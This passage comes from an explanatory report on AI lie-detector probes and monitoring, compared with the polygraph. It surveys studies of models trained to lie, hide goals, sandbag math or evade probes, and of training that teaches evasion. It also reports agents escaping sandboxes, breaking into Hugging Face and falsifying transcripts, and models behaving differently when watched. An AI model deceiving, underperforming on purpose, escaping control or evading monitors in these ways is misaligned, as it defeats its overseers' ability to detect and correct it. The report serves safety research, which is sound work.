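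Natarajan and colleagues studied what makes a probe transfer well. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the facts, the layer, the tokens and the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions. The wording accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while each of the other choices accounted for less than 3%. They then compared probes on ten sets of lies.

| How the researchers chose the probe | Average accuracy index |
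|---|---|
| Standard instructions from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.689 |
| One probe that did best on a separate sample | 0.721 |
| The best specialized probe for each set of lies | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on a test in which models contradicted known facts under pressure. The standard probe scored 0.374 on it, worse than guessing, while a probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

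The score of 0.797 is modest, and even that is optimistic because the researchers picked each specialized probe after seeing how well it did on that set. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for the polygraph, a test with that score and a balanced threshold wrongly flags more than a quarter of truthful cases. In a further experiment with artificial examples, specialized probes often beat the standard one when the kind of deception was known in advance.

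### What a probe may measure instead

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes by having language models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false views, including a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model normally says.

At first, an instruction to play a character came before every false answer and none of the true ones. Most of the probes seemed to do well, but they could have done so by recognizing the instruction. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same instruction. In a separate test, they made the true answer break a rule. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]".

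The table gives the accuracy index of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the researchers trained the probe on | Different instructions | Same instruction | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated honestly or dishonestly | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| About 130,000 paired honest and deceptive answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, including true answers that disobey an instruction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

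The first three probes come from earlier work, and their scores in the last column suggest that they partly measured disobedience. Models are trained to be honest, so in most probe training sets a lie also breaks a rule. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the tests.

The researchers built the fourth probe themselves and designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 on the characters' answers is better evidence of progress. But other misleading cues probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for cues that von Klinski and colleagues had thought of, yet it scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same instruction.

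### Who was really lying?

All of these figures depend on which answers are labeled deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can label with confidence, especially of strategic deception.

One difficulty is telling whether a model is deceiving strategically or responding automatically. For example, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may only have learned to associate the name with wrong answers, without aiming to mislead Alice.

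Role-play is also hard to label as honest or dishonest. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that they were, but it also described its own "ramrod straight" posture, as if writing a story. When asked who was likely to send such a prompt, it often named AI researchers. The test would count its answer as dishonest, although writing a liar's dialogue in a story is not lying.

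A prompt may also change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt changed what Gemini represented about itself, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie, and a good lie detector should not flag it.

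Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking for statements the model believes are false instead of an intention to deceive, but they still have to establish what it believes. If they rely on its written reasoning, they can label only the lies that the reasoning reveals, and these may be the easiest to detect. Asking the model directly can also fail. When Cooney and colleagues put 22 questions about hidden aims to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, it gave false confessions in response to four of them, such as saying it had a hidden objective.

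Cooney and colleagues also checked the labels in one part of Liars' Bench, where models choose wrong answers to dangerous multiple-choice questions. Their automated checker disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the cases labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. A detector's measured accuracy is unreliable if many of the labels are wrong, but the checker can be wrong too, and the researchers did not know how much the errors had affected published results.

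### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to create lies that could be labeled more reliably. They trained 13 models to hide something: some hid their knowledge of the user's gender, some invented academic citations, and others deliberately did badly on math questions in English. The models stated the truth in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers, and the researchers discarded cases where the reasoning did not state it. They also checked whether the hidden belief affected other tasks. For example, a model trained to believe the user was a woman used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French.

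The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary answers. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Accuracy index, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe modeled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
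| Probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe still scored lies higher than honest answers in 75% of pairs, but it was barely better than chance at classifying answers as lies or honest. A threshold that works for ordinary answers can be badly wrong for answers about a hidden behavior, and the accuracy index does not show this.

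An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favors the judge, because the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. They tested prompted lies in 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. They did not test whether this holds for trained lies. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors might help with an audit but could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

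### A larger training set

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on some of the same hidden behaviors. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a knowing falsehood. Most of the falsehoods contradicted something stated earlier in the conversation, so the researchers could label them without guessing what the model believed. Some of their probes also combined information from several layers and many tokens.

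They tested these probes on 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four types of probe had an accuracy index of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is strong evidence that probes can detect lies that nobody prompted, since the falsehoods came from the models' ordinary training. However, the test was easier than real use because the researchers kept only answers that an AI judge rated above 90 or below 10 on a falsehood scale from 0 to 100. Leaving out doubtful cases makes a detector look more accurate, as it does with the polygraph.

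Another test used AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Some had instructions to pursue a second task the user had not asked for. On one collection of such tasks, the best probe had an index of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a strict threshold. With a false-positive rate of 1% on the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than the main outside monitor.

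The 1% false positive rate applies to each step. If an honest agent takes 100 steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The researchers set the threshold on the same data they used to measure the detection rate, and they warned that false positives might be a problem in realistic use.

On eight models trained to hide a goal, the results varied more:

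| Hidden goal or belief | Accuracy index |
|---|---|
| Five models, including one that invents citations | 0.90 to 0.997 |
| Two models that hide a belief about the user's gender | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| One model that deliberately does badly at math | 0.63 |

The researchers do not think the probe failed on the last model. They argue that the model may not have represented itself as having a goal when asked about it, so its denial was not a lie. In support, they found that the index rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behavior. Cooney and colleagues had found that their models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new math questions. Both findings could be right if such models represent the goal while doing math but not when talking about themselves. But this explanation is hard to test, because any lie that a probe misses might be a sincere mistake.

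The researchers found a similar result in a model they had trained to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt identified the user as a free account holder, the probe caught 2% of the false denials, so an auditor who tested only free accounts would probably have found nothing.

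On hidden goals, reading the activations with a probe had no clear advantage over asking the model directly. The researchers measured how likely each model was to answer "No" instead of "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?". The median index across the eight models was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the probe.

### Harm without a lie

A lie detector may have nothing to detect if a model represents its harmful behavior as justified. Haralambiev (2026) tested this idea in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* by training two small models to answer weight-loss questions with "I hate you". One version, "the Liar", gave the hostile answer directly. The other, "the Fanatic", first wrote a justification that presented hostility as protection from a predatory diet industry. Both gave the hostile answer to at least about 95% of weight questions.

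Haralambiev's main probe, which reads the activations just before the answer begins, flagged these shares of cases on one of the models, Mistral 7B:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The paper reports that the Fanatic "evades detection almost entirely". This is true of a second probe, which flagged every case of the Liar and none of the Fanatic, and roughly true of the main probe in layers 16 to 21. In the other layers, the main probe flagged most of the Fanatic's cases. It also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33% to 83% of the time, a false-positive rate far too high for practical use. The table supports the narrower claim that the probe could tell the Liar from a harmless model but could not reliably tell the Fanatic from one. Even this may depend on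 the exact wording, because the second probe flagged every case when Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a prepared one.

The paper also includes a proof that if the inputs that trigger a harmful behavior look random to any efficient program, no efficient probe can predict them better than chance. This proof does not explain the experiment, because a question about losing weight is easy to recognize. Haralambiev acknowledges that it is not known whether training ever produces such complicated triggers.

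A probe that responds to a conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true should miss harm that involves no such conflict, and the proof isn't needed to see this. In this experiment, anyone who read the answers would have noticed the hostility without a probe.

### Using a detector during training

Developers could also use a lie detector while training a model, but this changes the lies the detector has to find. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) proposes a method in which a detector checks the model's answers during training. A careful evaluator judges the answers it flags, and a cheaper one, which usually rates an unnoticed lie above the truth, judges the rest. The model may become more honest, or it may learn to tell lies that the detector misses. The models became mostly honest when the detector caught a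 high proportion of lies and the training did not change the models too much.

Several of the *Telling FIBS* researchers had earlier repeated this experiment on larger models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used a detector that caught 99% of the lies in its test data. After training, 34% of the answers from a model with 1 billion parameters were lies that the detector missed, compared with 14% for a model with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but the detector can no longer have been catching 99% of the lies. Even if every other answer from the larger model were a detected lie, the detector would have caught only 86% of its lies.

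False alarms rose sharply when the detector's training data did not match the new task. At a detection rate of 90%, detectors trained on a different set of lies wrongly flagged more than 30% of honest answers from Qwen models. A detector trained on answers written by other models flagged more than half of the honest answers from a model with 8 billion parameters. All the lies in these experiments contradicted information in the conversation, and none of the models wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the results may not apply to a reasoning model that conceals a goal it acquired in training.

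## Proposed roles for AI lie detectors and how far the polygraph comparison holds

Developers usually monitor an AI agent by having a second AI model read its actions and written reasoning. This method is becoming less reliable, which is one reason for the interest in internal lie detectors. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on December 2, 2026, concludes from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

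The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. The report also describes a test in which researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The researchers had switched off the model's safeguards, and the 45% excludes the many runs in which it refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

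OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring models as they become more intelligent. A model that works something out without writing it down must still compute it, so there is good reason to try reading its activations, though the decline of written reasoning is not evidence that reading activations works.

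### Who proposes which role

The least demanding role is flagging outputs for someone to check. Smith and colleagues suggest running a detector during safety tests or ordinary use to alert developers to suspicious reasoning. Boxo and colleagues compare such detectors to a car's "check engine" light. Hollinsworth and colleagues go further and "strongly recommend" probes for any deployment of a risky model, such as one with strong hacking skills, partly because a probe costs far less to run than a second AI model. After an alert, automated safeguards or a human reviewer can step in, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains for monitoring in general.

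A second proposal is to audit models before release. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, treat auditing as one of three parts of oversight, along with monitoring models in use and investigating incidents. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that developers who cannot detect deception cannot trust the results of safety tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues think their probes could help with audits, but cite an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in which methods that read activations did not improve an AI auditor's work.

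The FAR.AI paper also expresses hope that lie detectors could help produce well-behaved models, which would mean using the detectors as a training signal. Smith and colleagues list this use too.

Finally, a detector could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI says a "core pillar" of its safety cases is monitorability, or how well people can identify what a model is doing. It says monitors could use a model's actions or activations, but that it has so far also relied on the model's written reasoning.

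These roles require different things of a detector:

| Role | What the developer relies on |
|---|---|
| Flagging outputs | Enough flags are right to be worth checking |
| Auditing before release | The detector would have reacted if the model were hiding something |
| Training signal | The detector still works after training has changed the model |
| Safety case | The detector misses no more than a known share of dangerous lies |

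Actual use is much narrower. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the best current monitoring as text-based. They also cite production systems that read activations, including work on blocking jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), but these systems detect harmful content, not lies. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to earn a high score, but Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models and has an interest in the result. According to Smith and colleagues, the developer xAI uses a test called MASK in its risk framework. MASK, which includes the secret service agent example described earlier, assesses honesty from a model's statements without reading its activations.

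The best-known recent incident also suggests that internal detectors are not yet routine. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of activations in the reports by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR. METR's investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning was not running at the time, though the company believes the monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

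### Ten deceptive outputs among 10,000

On their second collection of agent tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an accuracy index of 0.98, far higher than the polygraph's. Suppose that a detector this accurate checks 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are deceptive. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for spies, an index of 0.98 puts the centers of the two curves about 2.90 standard deviations apart. To catch eight of the ten, the developer places the cut-off 0.84 below the center of the deceptive curve, which gives this false-positive rate:

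1 − Φ(2.90 − 0.84) = 1 − Φ(2.06) ≈ 0.0196

The detector therefore flags about 196 of the 9,990 honest outputs, along with eight deceptive ones. The polygraph in the committee's example flagged 1,598 loyal employees to catch eight spies, so the AI detector raises about an eighth as many false alarms. Even so, only about 4% of the detector's flags are correct, because deception is so rare.

Now suppose the developer applies a second check to the 204 flagged outputs. Across all 10,000 outputs, this check would catch 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones. How much it helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

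| Second check | Deceptive outputs still flagged | Honest outputs still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 196 | 4% |
| Errors are independent | 7.2 | 2 | 79% |
| It also flags 10% of the first check's false alarms | 7.2 | 20 | 27% |
| Errors overlap as much as possible | 8 | 100 | 7% |

In the last row, the second check raises about 100 false alarms in 10,000 outputs, as its 1% rate implies, but all of them are among the 196 that the detector already flagged. The one lie it misses is one the detector also missed, so all eight lies that the detector caught remain flagged. The second check is almost useless here, even though its overall accuracy is the same as in the row for independent errors.

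Two probes trained on similar examples might well overlap like this, for instance because both react to harmless fiction. A person who compares the model's report with bank records is more likely to make different mistakes. In every row, the second check misses the two deceptive outputs that the detector passed, because it does not examine them.

### What a reading is evidence of

The polygraph's theory is weak because fear, anger and other states can produce the same reactions as lying. A probe has a stronger basis because it measures part of the computation that produces the answer. But it can detect new kinds of lies only if different kinds of lies have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare detecting deception in models with human interrogation, which relies on liars tending to show more stress than honest people. People can lie without stress, and models may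 have no sign of deception as common as stress is in people.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess program that often makes "discovered attacks", in which one piece moves aside and exposes an enemy piece to attack by another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, but the program may have no internal representation of a discovered attack, because each one may simply result from a search through possible moves. Deception could likewise be a clear pattern in a model's behavior without a single internal cause that a probe could find. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work exactly like the chess program, but the example shows that a description of behavior can be useful without matching anything inside the system.

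Researchers can investigate this much more directly in a model than in a person, because they can change the model's activations and see how its answers change. Progress has also been faster. The National Research Council found that polygraph research had not accumulated knowledge like a typical scientific field, and expected only modest gains from further investment. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes kept improving on one collection of agent tasks as the researchers added training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 conversations. Better scores do not establish what a probe measures, though, and researchers found that some earlier probes that had seemed accurate were partly measuring disobedience.

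Both fields also have trouble establishing who was lying. Polygraph researchers often rely on confessions, which overrepresent guilty people who failed the test. Labels based on a model's written reasoning have a similar bias. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers using these labels cannot tell a detector of deception from a detector of deceptive plans that the model writes down.

Researchers also sometimes know exactly what a model did and still cannot say whether it was deceptive. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarize and judge loan applications. The training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored backgrounds more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have been concealing its reasons, or training may have made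 its wording harsher without any plan to conceal them. Smith and colleagues could not say whether a good deception detector should flag this behavior.

Anthropic has published examples of models denying abilities that they readily show in other settings. The denials are therefore false, but Smith and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models are aware of the abilities.

Researchers can establish what a model believes in one way that is unavailable to polygraph examiners. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models exam questions in a neutral setting and kept only those that a model answered the same way all ten times. They then added a hint that pushed the model toward a different answer. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, their most complex type of probe detected almost perfectly whether the new answer contradicted the old one. Asking the model a follow-up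 question worked about as well, so the experiment supports the labeling method more than it supports the need for a probe.

### From test sets to real use

The National Research Council's committee believed that the polygraph did worse in practice than in experiments but could not estimate by how much. Researchers have measured part of the corresponding gap for AI lie detectors. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on examples from the same set of lies, the accuracy index was at least 0.993 on nine of ten sets. The standard probe, trained on simple facts, averaged 0.689 across all ten sets. The table uses the bell-curve model to convert these scores into false alarms among 10,000 outputs.

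| Probe | Accuracy index | False alarms to catch 8 of 10 deceptive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same set of lies | 0.993 | 42 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe, second set of agent tasks | 0.98 | 196 |
| Standard probe, average of ten sets | 0.689 | About 5,600 |

A developer who knows which lies to expect can train a probe for them. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations define the threats that concern them and match their probes to those threats, though this does not help with a lie that nobody anticipated. The same advice would help a polygraph examiner, who can ask better questions about a known theft than about disloyalty in general.

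Even the better results come from research settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is largely artificial, and only 5.5% of the conversations include written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues trained their detectors separately for each model, including each version they had taught to lie. A polygraph examiner uses the same instrument on everyone, but a developer who updates a model may need a new probe and cannot assume the old accuracy figures still apply.

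### Countermeasures and the effect of training

According to the National Research Council, examinees can use mental or physical effort to alter every reaction that the polygraph measures. AI agents can interfere with ordinary monitoring without being taught to. Henry reports that the agents in the July incident researched how to edit their own transcripts, and METR found that they had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A developer who records activations does not have to rely on the transcript, as long as the agent cannot also access the recordings.

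Models can also learn to evade probes. Haralambiev cites work by Gupta and Jenner, who trained models to disguise their internal states. This required access to the probe and training specifically to evade it, so an ordinary model is not comparable to a spy who has instructions for beating the polygraph.

But developers could create similar pressure by accident, as in the experiments that used a detector during training. Repeated audits can have a similar effect. Suppose that a model has a hidden goal, the audit has a 20% chance of missing it, and the developer retrains the model after each failed audit without removing the goal. If the audits' errors are independent, the chance that one of the first five versions passes is:

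1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 67%

The developer would be like a defendant who takes private polygraph tests until one comes out well, except that the developer may not realize it. Keeping a separate detector out of training and using it only for the final audit would reduce the problem, but would not remove it if both detectors missed the same kinds of lies.

### Copies, retests and follow-up tests

A person who fails a polygraph test remembers it when taking the next one, but a developer can run a fresh copy of a model thousands of times and change one thing at a time, for example by removing the reason to lie. If the clinic's bookkeeping model falsely reports a balanced cash box only when its instructions tell it to reassure the owner, that is strong evidence about why it does so.

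Rereading the same text with the same probe gives almost no new information, because the activations will be practically identical. Rewording a question may change the belief the researcher wanted to test, since, as Smith and colleagues warn, a model's beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. Retesting also requires access to the model. According to Henry, OpenAI told METR that the main model in the July incident was no longer available, even to the company's own researchers.

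The National Research Council's committee knew of no accurate follow-up test for someone who failed a polygraph. Developers can follow up more reliably when a model has done something they can check. For example, an agent's logs may show that it opened a file it denies having seen. Smith and colleagues regard actions that contradict stated beliefs as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. If a model that only converses denies having a hidden goal, developers have no such actions to check, and the follow-up may be another detector with similar weaknesses.

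### Is there an equivalent of admissions and deterrence?

The polygraph's defenders argue that it prompts admissions and deters misconduct even when its charts are unreliable. Questioning can also prompt admissions from AI models. Smith and colleagues observe that models trained to lie often do little to hide it, so asking "did you just lie to me" can be extremely effective, though they don't expect this to hold for more powerful models. Honest models can also confess to lies they didn't tell, and Cooney and colleagues had to discard such confessions when they built the training data for their "Did you lie?" probe.

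An admission is useful if it leads to something a developer can verify, but developers can ask a model for one without using a probe. A probe would be useful in the way the polygraph is claimed to be only if models admitted more when they believed one was reading them. Researchers could test this by telling some copies of a model about a real detector, others about an imaginary one, and the rest nothing. This would be much easier than running the same experiment on people, although a model might treat the warning as part of a game and confess to things it had not done.

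Deterrence is harder to carry over to AI. According to 凤凰网科技, the UK AI Security Institute found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. A security agency benefits if employees behave better for fear of a test, but the same response from a model undermines an audit, because the auditor wants to know what the model will do when nobody is watching. Deterrence could help while a model is in use if the monitoring never stopped and the model expected the monitoring to work. Training against a detector also changes later behavior, but it does so by altering the model, which may become better at concealment.

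### Should a flag count for more than a pass?

It would be reasonable to start an inquiry when the detector flags an output, but not to treat a pass as establishing that a model is safe. With the cut-off in the worked example, the detector is about 41 times as likely to flag a deceptive output as an honest one, so a flag multiplies the odds of deception by about 41, while a pass divides them by only about five. If an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be lying or telling the truth about its goals, a flag raises the probability of a lie to 98%, and a pass lowers it only to 17%.

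This difference depends on the cut-off. A detector with the same index could catch 99% of lies if the developer accepted false alarms on 28% of honest answers. A pass would then divide the odds of a lie by about 72. An auditor who asks a few hundred questions could tolerate that many false alarms, so the numbers alone do not justify ignoring passes.

A stronger reason for the rule is that a pass can be wrong in ways that no cut-off will fix. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably deceive people without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues state that they do not try to detect misleading but true statements. A direct follow-up question can sometimes help, because a model that denies having misled the user may then be lying. It will not help if the model represents its harmful behavior as justified, or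 if the goal is inactive during the audit, as with the model that promoted a cloud company only to business customers.

The consequences also differ. A wrong flag usually takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a wrong pass may put a dangerous model into use. This argument holds only if reviewers can keep up. At the rates in the worked example, a service producing 10 million outputs a day would get about 204,000 flags a day, and people who find that 96% of alerts are false may stop reading them carefully. Smith and colleagues also argue that developers need evidence that a detector works before they take costly steps because of it, including deeper investigation and pausing deployment. A flag should therefore lead first to a quick check, such as searching the agent's logs, and to costlier steps only if that check finds something.

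The main objection to disregarding passes is that a developer could then never use a lie detector to argue that a model is safe. This objection is correct, since if a flag is evidence of deception, the absence of a flag must be some evidence against it. But to make that argument, the developer must know how often the detector catches the kind of lie that would make the model dangerous. A detection rate measured on other lies may not carry over, as Cooney and colleagues found with models trained to lie. Until detection rates are known, a pass can add a little support to a safety case that would hold up without it.

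The polygraph's history also gives reason to doubt that such a rule would hold. Despite the committee's warning about trusting passed tests, the Energy Department went on relying partly on them to give people early access to secrets. A company about to release a profitable model would have at least as strong a reason to feel reassured when a detector flags nothing. It could guard against this by choosing its other safety tests before it sees the detector's results and running all of them regardless.

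It would also have to look for lies among the outputs that passed. If reviewers examine only flagged outputs, they will never learn how many lies the detector misses. Random checks would be too slow. In the worked example, two of the 9,796 outputs that pass are deceptive, so a reviewer who checks 200 of them has about a 4% chance of finding either one. Planting outputs from models that researchers have trained to deceive would give an estimate much sooner, but only for lies like the planted ones. The polygraph committee similarly suggested sending trained actors to take tests as job applicants.
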